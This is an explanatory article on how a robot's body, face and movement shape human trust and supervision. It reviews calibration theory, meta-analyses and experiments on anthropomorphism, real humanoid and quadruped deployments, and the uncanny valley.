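# How a robot's body and movement affect whether people trust and supervise it correctly

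## What does it mean to trust a robot too much or too little?

Research on human-robot trust combines robotics, psychology and human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers study what leads people to rely on a robot and whether that reliance suits what the robot can do. Many of their ideas come from earlier work on autopilots, ship navigation and plant controllers, which operators knew mostly through displays. A robot also has a body, so people notice its size, its face if it has one, and how it walks or reaches, usually well before they find out whether it does its job. Those impressions could raise or lower trust without any change in the robot's abilities. That would matter most for the people who have to decide when to watch a robot, overrule it or stop it.

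The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They defined it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, a survey of 33 experiments with robots, put this among the definitions that researchers cite most. Because it requires vulnerability, the definition excludes people who have nothing at stake. For example, a visitor who watches a robot arm through a factory window, with no order waiting on it and a wall in between, neither trusts nor distrusts the arm in this sense.

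Trust is an attitude, and reliance is behavior that can result from it, such as following a robot's advice or leaving it to work alone. Lee and See separate the two using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Circumstances often keep behavior from matching trust. A supervisor with six robots and two alarms to handle may leave one robot alone all morning without trusting it at all, and a supervisor who trusts a robot completely may still do the job by hand because setting up the robot takes too long. So leaving a robot unwatched is weak evidence of trust, and a high score on a trust questionnaire is weak evidence that a person will stop watching the robot.

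Trustworthiness is the degree to which a robot deserves reliance for a given task in a given setting. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between trust as a human attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Lee and See name three kinds of information that people can use to judge trustworthiness: what the machine has done so far (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it for (purpose). A robot's body offers hints about all three. Steady hands suggest competence, visible cameras suggest that the robot can see, and a soft round face suggests that its designers meant it for company.

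### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. If a hospital robot brings the right medicine to the right ward 80 times in 100, a nurse who expects 95 correct deliveries overtrusts it, and a nurse who expects 60 undertrusts it (Lee and See call this "distrust"). Overtrust can lead to misuse, where people rely on a machine outside the conditions in which it works, and undertrust can lead to disuse, where they turn down help they could have had. Lee and See's examples predate service robots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

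A supervisor's trust can be well calibrated on average but wrong for each robot. Suppose a second hospital robot gets 99 deliveries in 100 right and a third gets only 70, and a supervisor expects about 85 from each. The supervisor's average is almost perfect, but it doesn't help in deciding which robot to watch. Lee and See would say that this trust has poor resolution, because a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. Supervisors can easily make this mistake when robots that look the same run different software or are in different states of repair.

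Specificity concerns what a person's trust attaches to. Someone whose trust has high functional specificity trusts some functions of a machine and not others. For example, a buyer may have good reason to trust Spot, a four-legged industrial robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, to carry a camera around a plant. But the company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) requires anyone who subscribes to the AI software that interprets the pictures to acknowledge that its output may be wrong and needs independent verification before it is used to make a decision. An observer whose trust has low functional specificity will trust the software more after seeing Spot walk fluently, even though the walk is evidence only about the legs.

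Temporal specificity is the same idea applied to time. A person's trust has high temporal specificity if it rises and falls with the machine's capability from one moment to the next. For example, a supervisor might look up from other work when a delivery robot moves from dry concrete onto a wet ramp. If the supervisor instead forms an opinion of the robot in the first week and keeps it all year, that trust has low temporal specificity. The way a robot moves might help people adjust their trust from moment to moment, but its shape can't help much because it stays the same when the floor, the light or the software changes.

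### When appearance is a fair guide

People judge a robot by its looks mostly because they see those first. *A Shaky Foundation for Trust* (van den Brule, 2010), a master's thesis at Radboud University Nijmegen that includes an experiment with smooth and shaky virtual robots, separates a robot's task performance from its appearance and behavioral style, which covers everything else about it, such as its size, body shape and manner of moving. An observer can take in the style at a glance but has to rely on the robot at least once to observe its performance. Until then, the observer has to judge the robot by its style, and four outcomes are possible.

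| | Robot's actual trustworthiness is low | Robot's actual trustworthiness is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Person perceives it as high** | Overtrust | Calibrated (high) |
| **Person perceives it as low** | Calibrated (low) | Undertrust |

Van den Brule's human example of overtrust, the upper left corner, is a con man who poses as a respectable businessman and disappears with the investments. The undertrusted robot in the opposite corner would do its job well but make a poor impression through the way it behaves.

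He separates performance from style a little too sharply. On his account, only task performance affects how much trust a robot deserves, and style affects only the impression it makes. But a robot that shakes will eventually spill something, and a large, heavy one can lift more and hit harder. A robot's body is sometimes part of its performance and often at least a sign of it, so it is reasonable to consider the body when judging how far to trust the robot.

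Whether a supervisor should rely on a robot's appearance depends on cue validity, which is how well a visible feature indicates reliability. Smoothness is a valid cue, and worth using, if robots that move smoothly fail less often than jerky ones. If both kinds fail equally often, smoothness is no guide to reliability. Relying on appearance is a mistake only when the cue is invalid or when a person gives a weak cue too much weight.

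To illustrate what such mistakes cost, suppose a supervisor can check each task a robot completes. A check costs 2 and always catches a fault, while a missed fault costs 20. If the robot succeeds with probability *r*, leaving a task unchecked costs 20 × (1 − *r*) on average, while checking it always costs 2. These costs are equal at *r* = 0.9, so checking saves money when the robot is less reliable than that and wastes money when it is more reliable.

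| Reliability the supervisor believes in | True reliability | What the supervisor does | Average cost per task | Lowest possible cost | Loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Leaves it unchecked | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Checks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | Checks | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The supervisor in the bottom row overtrusts the robot, by definition, but loses nothing, because they would also have checked if they had known the true figure. An error causes a loss only when the belief and the truth fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and the size of the loss depends on how far the truth is from the threshold. Believing 0.91 when the truth is 0.89 leads to a loss of only 0.2 per task. Believing 0.5 would be a much larger misjudgment, but it would cause no loss because 0.5 and 0.89 are both below the threshold.

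The threshold also moves with the stakes. It equals 1 minus the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed fault, so if a missed fault costs 200, checking pays for any robot below 0.99. The overtrusting supervisor in the top row, who believes in 0.95, would then check every task and come to no harm. People do seem to respond to stakes in roughly this way. In a driving-simulator experiment that Law and Scheutz describe, some participants believed that they would get a mild electric shock if the self-driving car crashed. They took the controls more often than the others, though the car drove no worse for them. (They also gave distrust as their reason, so the shock may have changed the attitude as well as the action.)

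The same prices show how much a valid cue can save. Suppose half of a fleet moves smoothly and half jerkily, and the supervisor checks only the jerky robots. If the smooth robots succeed 95% of the time and the jerky ones 80%, this habit costs an average of 1.5 per task. A supervisor who ignored the cue would go by the fleet's average reliability of 87.5% and check everything, at a cost of 2 per task. If both kinds instead succeed 87.5% of the time, the habit costs 2.25, while checking everything still costs 2. Compared with checking everything, the same habit saves 0.5 per task in the first fleet and adds 0.25 in the second, because movement predicts reliability only in the first.

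### What a study has to show

Claims that a robot's looks mislead people are common, but fewer studies can support them than it might appear. To support such a claim, a study has to vary the robot's looks while keeping its performance the same, then compare people's trust with that performance.

If a company's humanoid drops fewer boxes than its wheeled robot, people may trust the humanoid more simply because it performs better. Researchers can rule out that explanation by showing participants the same successes, errors and timing from each body. Psychologists have long used this design to study how people judge other people. In a 1973 experiment by Clifford and Walster, which Van den Brule describes, teachers estimated a child's intelligence from a report card with a photograph attached. They gave higher estimates when the child in the photograph was attractive. Many robot studies use the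 same design. In one by Ghazali and colleagues, which Law and Scheutz summarize, a robot had either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy facial expression. Participants trusted the trustworthy face more, both in a survey and in their decisions about whether to take the robot's advice.

Studies tend to fall short in comparing trust with the robot's performance, and a rise in trust doesn't necessarily mean overtrust. Imagine a robot that succeeds 80% of the time. People who see it in a plain metal case expect 60%, and people who see it with a head and arms expect 75%. The human-like body has raised trust by 15 points and made it more accurate. At the prices used above, it hasn't changed anyone's behavior, since everyone still checks. If the two groups had expected 80% and 95%, the same 15-point rise would have turned an accurate expectation into one that was too high. When the robot performs identically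 for both groups, a difference in their expectations shows that its form has left at least one group with a wrong belief, but not which one. Many studies can't answer that question because they measure trust as an average on a rating scale, say 5.6 out of 7, which doesn't correspond to any success rate.

Two findings from outside the study of robot bodies support the distinction between more trust and too much trust. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people monitored automation of constant reliability. Participants who scored high for complacency, a general readiness to trust machines, detected 53.4% of the failures, while those who scored low detected only 18.7%. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, found that high trust could also accompany poor performance. The scenario with an unreliable robot ended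 with the highest trust (73.2 on the model's scale) and the lowest rate of task success (33.4%), while the scenario with the lowest trust had the highest productivity. The teams were simulated and the figures follow from Kalluri's rules for updating trust, so they demonstrate that trust can be high without being accurate, but they do not show how often this happens.

The word "trust" is also ambiguous. Law and Scheutz distinguish performance-based trust, the belief that a robot is reliable and competent without supervision, from relation-based trust, the belief that it will be sincere and considerate as a social partner. They suggest that a nursing home might welcome a robot as a companion but not let it sort residents' pills. In the experiments they surveyed, researchers often asked about one kind of trust and measured the other. A friendly face that raises relation-based trust may not affect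 whether people check the robot's work.

Measures of behavior avoid some of these problems. Van den Brule mentions neglect time, which is how long an operator can leave a robot unattended. Law and Scheutz's survey describes a study in which Chen and colleagues counted how rarely participants stepped in while a robot cleared a table. Both measure reliance, which workload and stakes also affect, but an experimenter can compare them with a correct answer. In the checking example, the correct number of checks on a robot with a reliability of 0.95 is zero.

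Even a study that does all of this has a limit. When an experimenter gives every robot body the same performance, appearance and movement can't predict reliability. Participants who rely on these cues anyway will misjudge the robots in the laboratory, as they would in any fleet where looks and reliability are unrelated. Whether they would also misjudge the robots in an actual warehouse depends on whether the smooth or human-like ones there work better, and researchers can find that out only by measuring the robots rather than people.

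### Who watches, and where

Supervisors, users and bystanders all have to judge how much to trust a robot, but they have very different amounts of information. A supervisor is responsible for watching the robot and may have logs, alarms and a memory of past failures. A user is the person the robot serves. A bystander happens to encounter the robot, often has only its body and movement to judge by, and only wants to get past it safely. The same robot can deserve one person's trust but not another's. For example, Spot may be dependable at inspecting pumps, but Boston Dynamics' terms prohibit using it in homes, or near children and others who may not appreciate its hazards, except as the documentation provides.

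As of late 2026, most of the humanoids in regular work are in warehouses and factories, but estimates of how many there are differ. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites figures from the market-research firm IDC showing that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. About 30% of these went into real-world work, and the rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centers. *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) puts the total at about 19,100, with more than 70% going to industrial and commercial uses. The two counts are unlikely both to be right about where most of the robots went unless they classify customers very differently. For example, one might count a data-collection center as research and the other as industry.

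Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic warehouse bins) at the logistics company GXO's site in Georgia. It moved about 25,000 at facilities of the parts maker Schaeffler, where Agility reports an operational accuracy of roughly 98%. At the prices in the checking example, a robot with 98% accuracy isn't worth checking, but that figure covers only moving totes. Sellers notes that each of these deployments involves one task in one controlled area. GXO also plans to try Apollo, a humanoid from Apptronik, on a wider range of jobs from 2027. The two companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years if the trials meet their safety and productivity targets, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

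Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, expect single factories to run hundreds of connected humanoids. In their factory scenario, a human supervisor approves exceptions, and they consider the human side of such a system successful if people can anticipate the fleet, rely on it and override it. A supervisor can't watch hundreds of robots at once, so they have to choose which ones to look at, and how a robot looks and moves from across the floor is one of the easiest cues to use.

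Many four-legged robots have gone into police work. KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026) covers Spot's arrival in the city's bomb squad. Terpstra's *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (2026) reports that the US immigration agency ICE has a contract to use Spot in places that could be hazardous to people, such as tunnels at the southwestern border. Ζώταλη's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας* (2026) covers robot dogs in security work, including with the municipal police of Athens. Officers supervise the robots in these cases, but many of the other people who meet them are bystanders who didn't choose to. Boston Dynamics requires public safety customers to prepare a communications strategy about public use of the robot and review it with the company, which suggests that it regards the public's reaction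 as a separate problem from whether the robot works.

The person controlling a home robot may be somewhere else. NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, sells for about $20,000 and works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, says that AI handles some tasks and remote staff take over the rest. The company's video of the robot's new hands shows them screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes, but engineers had programmed some of the movements beforehand or steered them live. Other operators guide humanoids through chores to train them. Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes one who can spend eight hours pouring the same cup of coffee. Dexterity is therefore a poor cue to what the software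 can do alone, and an owner who has watched such a robot handle wine glasses under a skilled operator has learned very little about whether it can handle them without one.

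## Do human-like bodies raise trust?

Human-like bodies raise trust on average, at least when researchers measure it with a questionnaire. But the results vary a lot: several experiments found no effect, and in one survey a more human face made people trust a robot less. The usual explanation for why a body should matter is that people make a series of inferences from how a robot looks to what it will do. Some of the disagreement comes from experiments in which people made the first inference but not the last.

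### How a body creates expectations

People first put a robot in a category, and they need few cues to see something as person-like. Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, mention that people tend to see faces in the fronts of cars. They also discuss an influential theory that people apply social rules to machines without thinking, though they consider the evidence for it far from conclusive for robots. Barrow and Moore (2025), in *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness*, cite research showing that people judge a stranger's character, including trustworthiness, from their face in under a tenth of a second.

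A human-like body suggests abilities that the robot hasn't shown. People with eyes can usually see, people who speak fluently can usually understand a reply, and someone who can carry a tray across a room will probably notice water on the floor. Guessing one ability from another works well with people because these abilities go together, but they needn't in a robot, whose eyes may be a picture on a screen while its cameras sit in its chest. A human-like body can also suggest intentions. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) starts from a social psychology theory that people judge one another on competence, meaning skill, and warmth, meaning good intentions. A robot's face could affect either judgment.

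Finally, people use the abilities they think a robot has to predict how it will behave in a particular task. A visitor who assumes from a hospital robot's face that it understands speech will expect it to halt when someone shouts "stop", and so may step in front of it. That expectation is wrong if the robot responds only to a button on its back.

In July 2024, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*, this is the first of his three laws of robotics, which adds that people won't accept a robot unless it delivers what its looks promise or slightly more.

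Brooks's rule is about acceptance, which is different from calibration. Suppose a humanoid and a box on wheels both complete 80% of their jobs, but people expect 90% from the humanoid and 60% from the box. Under the rule, people will be disappointed in the humanoid and pleased with the box. Yet they misjudged the box by 20 percentage points and the humanoid by only 10. If a robot slightly exceeds the expectations its looks create, people slightly undertrusted it at first. That may suit a manufacturer, but it leads a supervisor to make some unnecessary checks. The rule also depends on people seeing the robot work. A bystander who passes it once in a corridor may never discover that its looks were misleading.

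Barrow and Moore, citing Kwon, Jung and Knepper, say that a mismatch between a robot's expected and actual abilities can cause a profound loss of trust, especially when the robot makes mistakes or misunderstands someone. Pagliarani and colleagues include perceptual alignment among their three requirements for a trustworthy robot, meaning that interacting with it should give people an accurate understanding of its capabilities and role. By that standard, a robot that does its job safely and predictably could still fall short if its body led people to expect more than it can do.

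### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average effect. Hancock, Billings and colleagues published the first large one in this field, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, in 2011. They collected 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, of which ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experimental comparisons. They divided robot features into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality, proximity and anthropomorphism.

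In the correlational studies, trust rose with the robot's performance (a correlation of 0.34) and had almost no relationship with its attributes (0.03, with a confidence interval that included zero). On these figures, looks hardly matter. Hancock and colleagues describe two military cases that fit this pattern. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work, though the Talon is a small tracked vehicle that doesn't look human. Soldiers in Iraq never used an armed robot called SWORD in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

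Attributes had a much larger effect in the experiments in the same meta-analysis. Changing a robot's performance shifted average trust by 0.71 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and changing its attributes shifted it by 0.47. A shift of 0.47 means that the average person in the more trusting group trusts the robot more than about 68% of the other group does. The performance figure comes from only two studies, while the attributes figure comes from eight. Experiments are better evidence of cause than correlations, so the 2011 paper never gave strong grounds for saying that appearance doesn't matter.

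Ten years later, Hancock's group published an update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, which kept the division into human, robot and contextual factors and identified more features that significantly affect trust. Kalluri, whose simulation uses the update as a benchmark, reports correlations with trust of 0.60 for performance and 0.45 for attributes. Kalluri gives the size of the evidence base as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. The figure of 142 is the sum of the counts for six categories of factor, so it may include some studies more than once.

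Khan and Thurow (2026), in *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, interpret Hancock's work as showing that performance and attributes such as appearance and personality are the dominant predictors of trust. *Botson* (2026), a paper about a low-cost social robot, cites Kaplan and colleagues for the view that personality and behavior also contribute strongly. A reader who compares these statements with the 0.03 from 2011 might conclude that people increasingly trust robots for their looks.

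Converting all the figures to the same scale makes that conclusion doubtful. The table gives each effect as *d*, using the standard conversion for two groups of equal size.

| Source of the figures | Performance | Attributes | Attributes relative to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, correlational studies | 0.72 (5 studies) | 0.06 (5 studies) | 8% |
| 2011, experiments | 0.71 (2 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) | 66% |
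| Update, as Kalluri reports it | 1.50 (66 studies) | 1.01 (24 studies) | 67% |

Both effects have roughly doubled since the experiments of 2011, so attributes matter no more relative to the other factor than they did then. Their effect seems to have grown enormously only when compared with the correlational studies of the same year.

The term "attributes" has also broadened. Kalluri's list includes transparency and predictability, which concern how well people can understand what a robot is doing. Kalluri gives transparency, warmth and communication the same correlation of 0.45 because that is the figure for the whole category, so it can't show how much a head and arms contribute. Personality, too, mostly concerns how a robot talks and behaves. Later research supports the claim that trust depends on more than performance, but it doesn't show that trust increasingly depends on the body.

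Two other meta-analyses, both summarized in *Talking body*, looked at human-likeness more directly. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) covered 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that human-like design had a medium-sized positive effect on people interacting with robots, both overall and on trust specifically. Those totals cover all the outcomes they examined, so there is less evidence on trust alone. The other analysis covered 108 samples and about 11,000 people dealing with robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, and also found a positive effect on trust.

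Robot attributes that raise trust on average can still fail to raise it in many situations. In the eight attribute experiments from 2011, sampling error explains only about 27% of the variation between results, so most of it probably reflects real differences between robots, tasks and people. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Hancock and colleagues estimated, these attributes would have no effect on trust or lower it in about one situation in seven. In about a quarter of situations, the effect would be below 0.2, the size researchers conventionally call small. Eight studies are too few to make these proportions precise, but they suggest that we should expect occasional null results.

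### Experiments in which form changed trust

Barrow and Moore tested whether a baby-like face makes a robot seem trustworthy, as it does with people. They used Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a translucent mask, so they could easily change its features. Each of the 32 participants sat in front of the robot and saw eight faces, which combined large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thick or thin eyebrows. Participants rated each face on five statements, such as "I can trust the robot", using a seven-point scale.

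Faces with round eyes averaged 4.31 and faces with narrow eyes 3.75. Participants also risked more on the round-eyed robots in an investment game. The effect of eyebrow width narrowly missed statistical significance. The paper's abstract lists eye size among the features that matter, but size had a significant effect only in combination with shape. Small eyes scored best when they were round and worst when they were narrow. In interviews, some participants called the large eyes "alien in appearance", so the researchers may have enlarged them too much to test the effect of size fairly.

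The participants could judge the robot only by its face. They couldn't talk to it, and they never learned how it had responded to their investment. The five ratings also rose and fell together, so a face that seemed honest seemed reliable as well. This is the low functional specificity described earlier, occurring at first meeting. The experiment provides less evidence about human-likeness, because all eight faces were human. It shows that the kind of face matters, but not whether having a face is better than having none.

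Schreiter, Morillo-Mendez and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction*, came closer to testing that. They seated NAO, a small humanoid, on top of a driverless warehouse truck, as if it were the driver. Participants walked toward the truck along a two-meter-wide corridor and had to pass it three times. The truck moved at 0.6 meters per second and randomly curved left, curved right or went straight. Average trust was 59.7 among the nineteen people who met the truck with the mock driver and 52.5 among the fourteen who met it without.

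The researchers describe this as a medium to large effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The *p*-value was 0.051 and the confidence interval just included zero. The groups also had different proportions of women, with 13 of the 19 people who met the driver and 5 of the 14 who didn't.

Another problem is that NAO turned its head to follow anyone who came within about two meters, until they had passed. The truck's sensors detected people in both conditions, but only NAO's head movement showed people this. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from knowing they had been detected rather than from NAO's human shape, and a lamp that signaled detection might have worked as well. The head movement was also easy to misread, because people tend to assume that a driver who is looking at them will steer around them. This truck followed one of its three routes at a constant speed wherever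 the head was pointing. Schreiter and colleagues warn that raising trust purely through appearance could be dangerous if, for example, the vehicle failed to brake for someone.

In some studies, human-likeness affected trust only at extreme levels. In one of these, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Krishnamurthy, 2021), participants watched videos of robots that introduced themselves as household caretakers and described what they could do. The robots varied in how human they looked and in their apparent gender (male or female) and race (white or Black). Gender and race made no significant difference to trust. Trust correlated strongly with ratings of qualities such as likability and intelligence. Krishnamurthy takes this as evidence that the measures are reliable, but participants might equally have formed one general impression of each robot and repeated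 it on every scale.

Comparisons between commercial robots are harder to interpret because the products differ in many ways. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* describes a study by Ahmad and colleagues in which older adults in Pakistan found NAO more trustworthy than Miro, which resembles a small animal, or Vector, a palm-sized robot on tracks. These robots differ in size, voice and abilities as well as in human-likeness. Participants' acceptance depended just as much on language, cultural fit and usefulness. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* (Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek, 2022) reports that in an experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay (2020), human-likeness significantly predicted both trust and compliance, as did the robot's behaviour.

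A human-like face can also lower trust. Pinney, Carroll and Newbury (2022), in *Human-robot interaction*, surveyed 74 people online about pictures of the Canbot U03, a robot with screens on its face and chest. They edited the pictures to give the robot cartoon expressions, human eyes, different colors, and clashing combinations, such as a happy face above a danger symbol. Participants found a cartoon face more trustworthy than a human one. Of the 37 people who said they trusted the original robot, 20 stopped trusting it or became unsure when it had a human-like face.

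That is a large drop, though the count probably overstates it. People who already trusted the robot could only give the same answer or a lower one, and some people will change their answer to almost any question when asked again. The researchers also told participants at the start that trusting something meant believing that it was good and honest and wouldn't harm them, or that it was safe and reliable, so an answer could be about the robot's character or about how well it was made. Still, the result counts against any simple rule that people trust a robot more the more human it is.

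### Experiments in which it didn't

Haresamudram and colleagues compared two bodies, a smart speaker and a humanoid robot, and gave each four voices that varied in how human they sounded. Participants watched a video of one combination interacting with someone, then filled in two trust questionnaires, one designed to measure trust in people (competence, benevolence, integrity) and one for trust in technology (functionality, helpfulness, reliability). Neither the body nor the voice had a significant effect on trust.

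Both the body and the voice affected how human the agent seemed to participants, and voice may have had the stronger influence. Participants saw the robot as more human than the speaker, but this didn't lead them to trust it more. Because they noticed the difference, this null result is more informative than one from an experiment in which nobody did. The study may still have missed a small effect on trust.

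Christoforakos and colleagues varied both how human-like a robot was and how it behaved. In their first study, 155 people watched a video, about a minute long, of the humanoid robot Pepper playing a shell game, in which it guessed which of three shells hid a small object. The competent version guessed right three times out of four, and the incompetent version once out of four, slightly worse than chance. In the more human-like condition, the robot had a name, spoke with a male voice, and pointed at the shell. In the other condition, it had no name and showed its answers as text on its tablet.

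Competence raised both people's willingness to rely on the robot in future and their belief that it was trustworthy. A second study with 157 people varied the robot's warmth by making its intentions agree or conflict with those of a human player it advised. Warmth also raised trust. Neither effect was stronger for the more human-like robot, although the researchers had predicted that both would be.

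This null result means that human-likeness didn't change how much competence or warmth mattered to trust. It doesn't show whether people trust a human-like robot more overall. Participants who saw the robot as more human did give more weight to its competence and warmth when judging its trustworthiness, but that could reflect differences between the participants. Everyone saw the same Pepper robot, with the same head and arms, so the study is better evidence about names, voices and gestures than about bodies. *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* gives the unchanged body as a possible reason for the lack of an effect.

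There are also null results from industrial robots, which Schreiter and colleagues discuss because their own result differed. Terzioğlu, Mutlu and Şahin put sunglasses on a robot arm and gave it breathing-like movements and a gaze. People found it more sociable and likable but didn't trust it more. Onnasch and Hildebrandt attached a screen with a face to an arm, and this didn't affect trust either. (It did affect attention, which is a separate question from trust.)

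### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to credit any one of them with the split.

| Study | What changed | What participants saw | Effect on rated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrow and Moore | Eyes and eyebrows | Real robot head, no task | Higher for round eyes |
| Schreiter and colleagues | Humanoid "driver" with a moving gaze | Real truck in a corridor | Higher, but borderline |
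| Krishnamurthy | Human resemblance | Video of a speech | Changed only at extreme levels |
| Pinney and colleagues | Cartoon or human face | Edited pictures | Lower for the human face |
| Haresamudram and colleagues | Speaker or humanoid, four voices | Video of an interaction | None found |
| Christoforakos and colleagues | Name, voice and gestures | Video of a game with a score | Didn't alter the effect of competence or warmth |

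The mixed results can't be explained by whether people saw a video or a physical robot. Videos produced an effect in Krishnamurthy's study and none in Haresamudram's, and physical robots have also produced both results. But the medium may matter for particular features. Barrow and Moore were surprised that larger eyes didn't help, because earlier studies had found that they did, including one by Song and colleagues that showed flat designs on a computer screen. Eyes that look appealing on a screen might be unsettling on a physical robot. However, the Furhat's large eyes were also badly proportioned, which may explain the difference instead. People who watch a video also have nothing at stake, so the trust they report may be closer to a guess about how much they would trust the robot if they had to.

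The choice of measure explains more, mainly why people's ratings of trust differ from their behavior. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) varied how human-like a partner was in a cooperative task. Human-likeness affected how much people trusted the partner but not how much they relied on it. Christoforakos and colleagues describe a similar result from Kulms and Kopp's work with computer agents, in which human-likeness raised the trust people reported, but competence seemed essential for trust shown in behavior. Hancock and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that nearly all the evidence consisted of ratings collected once, after a single interaction. If human-likeness mostly affects ratings, that evidence will make bodies look more important to supervision than they are.

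Trust ratings can also reflect something other than confidence in the robot's work. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people's performance on a joint task had no significant relationship with their overall trust in the robot, and those who did better rated it as less reliable. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship between performance and trust. Trust seems to have varied with the tone of the conversation. In *Trust Interplay*, Manor, Parush and Erel found that a robot's performance influenced cognitive trust, roughly confidence in its ability, but not affective trust, which is closer to an emotional bond. A questionnaire about feelings could therefore miss a change in performance that matters a great deal to a supervisor.

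But the way trust is measured can't explain every difference between studies. Schreiter's team used the same questionnaire as Onnasch and Hildebrandt, one designed for industrial robots, and got different results. Haresamudram's team used two questionnaires based on different ideas of trust and found no effect on either.

Schreiter and colleagues think the difference came from the task. The earlier industrial studies involved handing over objects or manipulating them precisely, so participants had reason to wonder whether the robot would succeed. In the corridor study, participants probably assumed the truck would get past. People who doubt that a robot can do its job may watch the job and pay less attention to the robot's face.

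This fits several of the other results. The participants who judged Furhat's eyes had not seen it do anything, while those who watched the shell game could see a running score. It also fits the chain, since guessing at abilities from a body is most useful when there is no better evidence. The size of the change doesn't fully explain the effect on trust either. Haresamudram's experiment replaced a speaker with a humanoid, which is a much bigger change than adding sunglasses to an arm, but it had no more effect on trust.

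None of these studies tested the task explanation directly. That would require showing people the same robot with two different bodies, letting half of them see its success rate, and checking whether the body mattered less to that half. The shell game study came close, but all its participants saw the score and the same body. If the explanation is right, a human-like form should have the most influence on bystanders and new users, who have little else to judge by, and less influence on a supervisor who checks the robot's record.

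## Does the uncanny valley lower trust or only liking?

Most of the robots in these experiments are easy to tell apart from people. In a 1970 essay, the Japanese robotics professor Masahiro Mori made a well-known prediction about robots that look much more human. He proposed that people feel more affinity for a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it looks almost human and affinity gives way to revulsion. Affinity would return as the robot became even more human-like, and would be highest for a healthy person. Mori called the dip the uncanny valley.

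Mori also claimed that movement exaggerates the curve, so that a moving robot falls further into the valley than a still one. One of his examples was a realistic prosthetic hand, which looks fine at a glance but shocks someone who shakes it and finds it cold and limp. He thought a hand that also moved would be worse. He put a corpse at the bottom of the valley for still things and a zombie at the bottom for moving ones.

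Mori sketched the curve from examples like these, without measurements, and advised designers to stop at the first peak. The Japanese word on his vertical axis has no exact English equivalent. Translators have used both "familiarity" and "affinity", neither of which means trust, so the hypothesis could hold for liking but not for trust.

### Liking and money

Mathur and Reichling (2016) tested both trust and liking in *Navigating a social world with robot partners*. Earlier researchers had often compared a handful of robots, or used software to blend a robot's face with a person's. Mathur and Reichling instead searched Google Images for phrases such as "robot face" and took the first 80 pictures that met their criteria. Each had to show a real robot built to interact with people, and they left out toys and copies of famous people. One group of online participants rated how mechanical or human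 each face looked. A separate group of 342 rated how friendly and enjoyable, or how creepy, an everyday interaction with the robot might be. According to Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?*, Mathur used two groups because people who answer both questions may guess that their answers ought to be related.

Liking rose with human-likeness at first, then fell well below neutral, and recovered for the faces that looked most human. The curve was nearly identical when the researchers kept only the faces that showed little emotion. They found it again with digitally edited faces, including a series of six that differed only in how mechanical or human they looked.

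The researchers measured trust with an investment game. Each player had imaginary money and chose how much to send to the robot in a picture. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the robot then "decided" how much to give back. Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"* reports that participants who did well were promised a real bonus, so their choices had some consequences. As the faces became more human-like, players sent less money at first and then more, and they sent the most to the most human-like robots.

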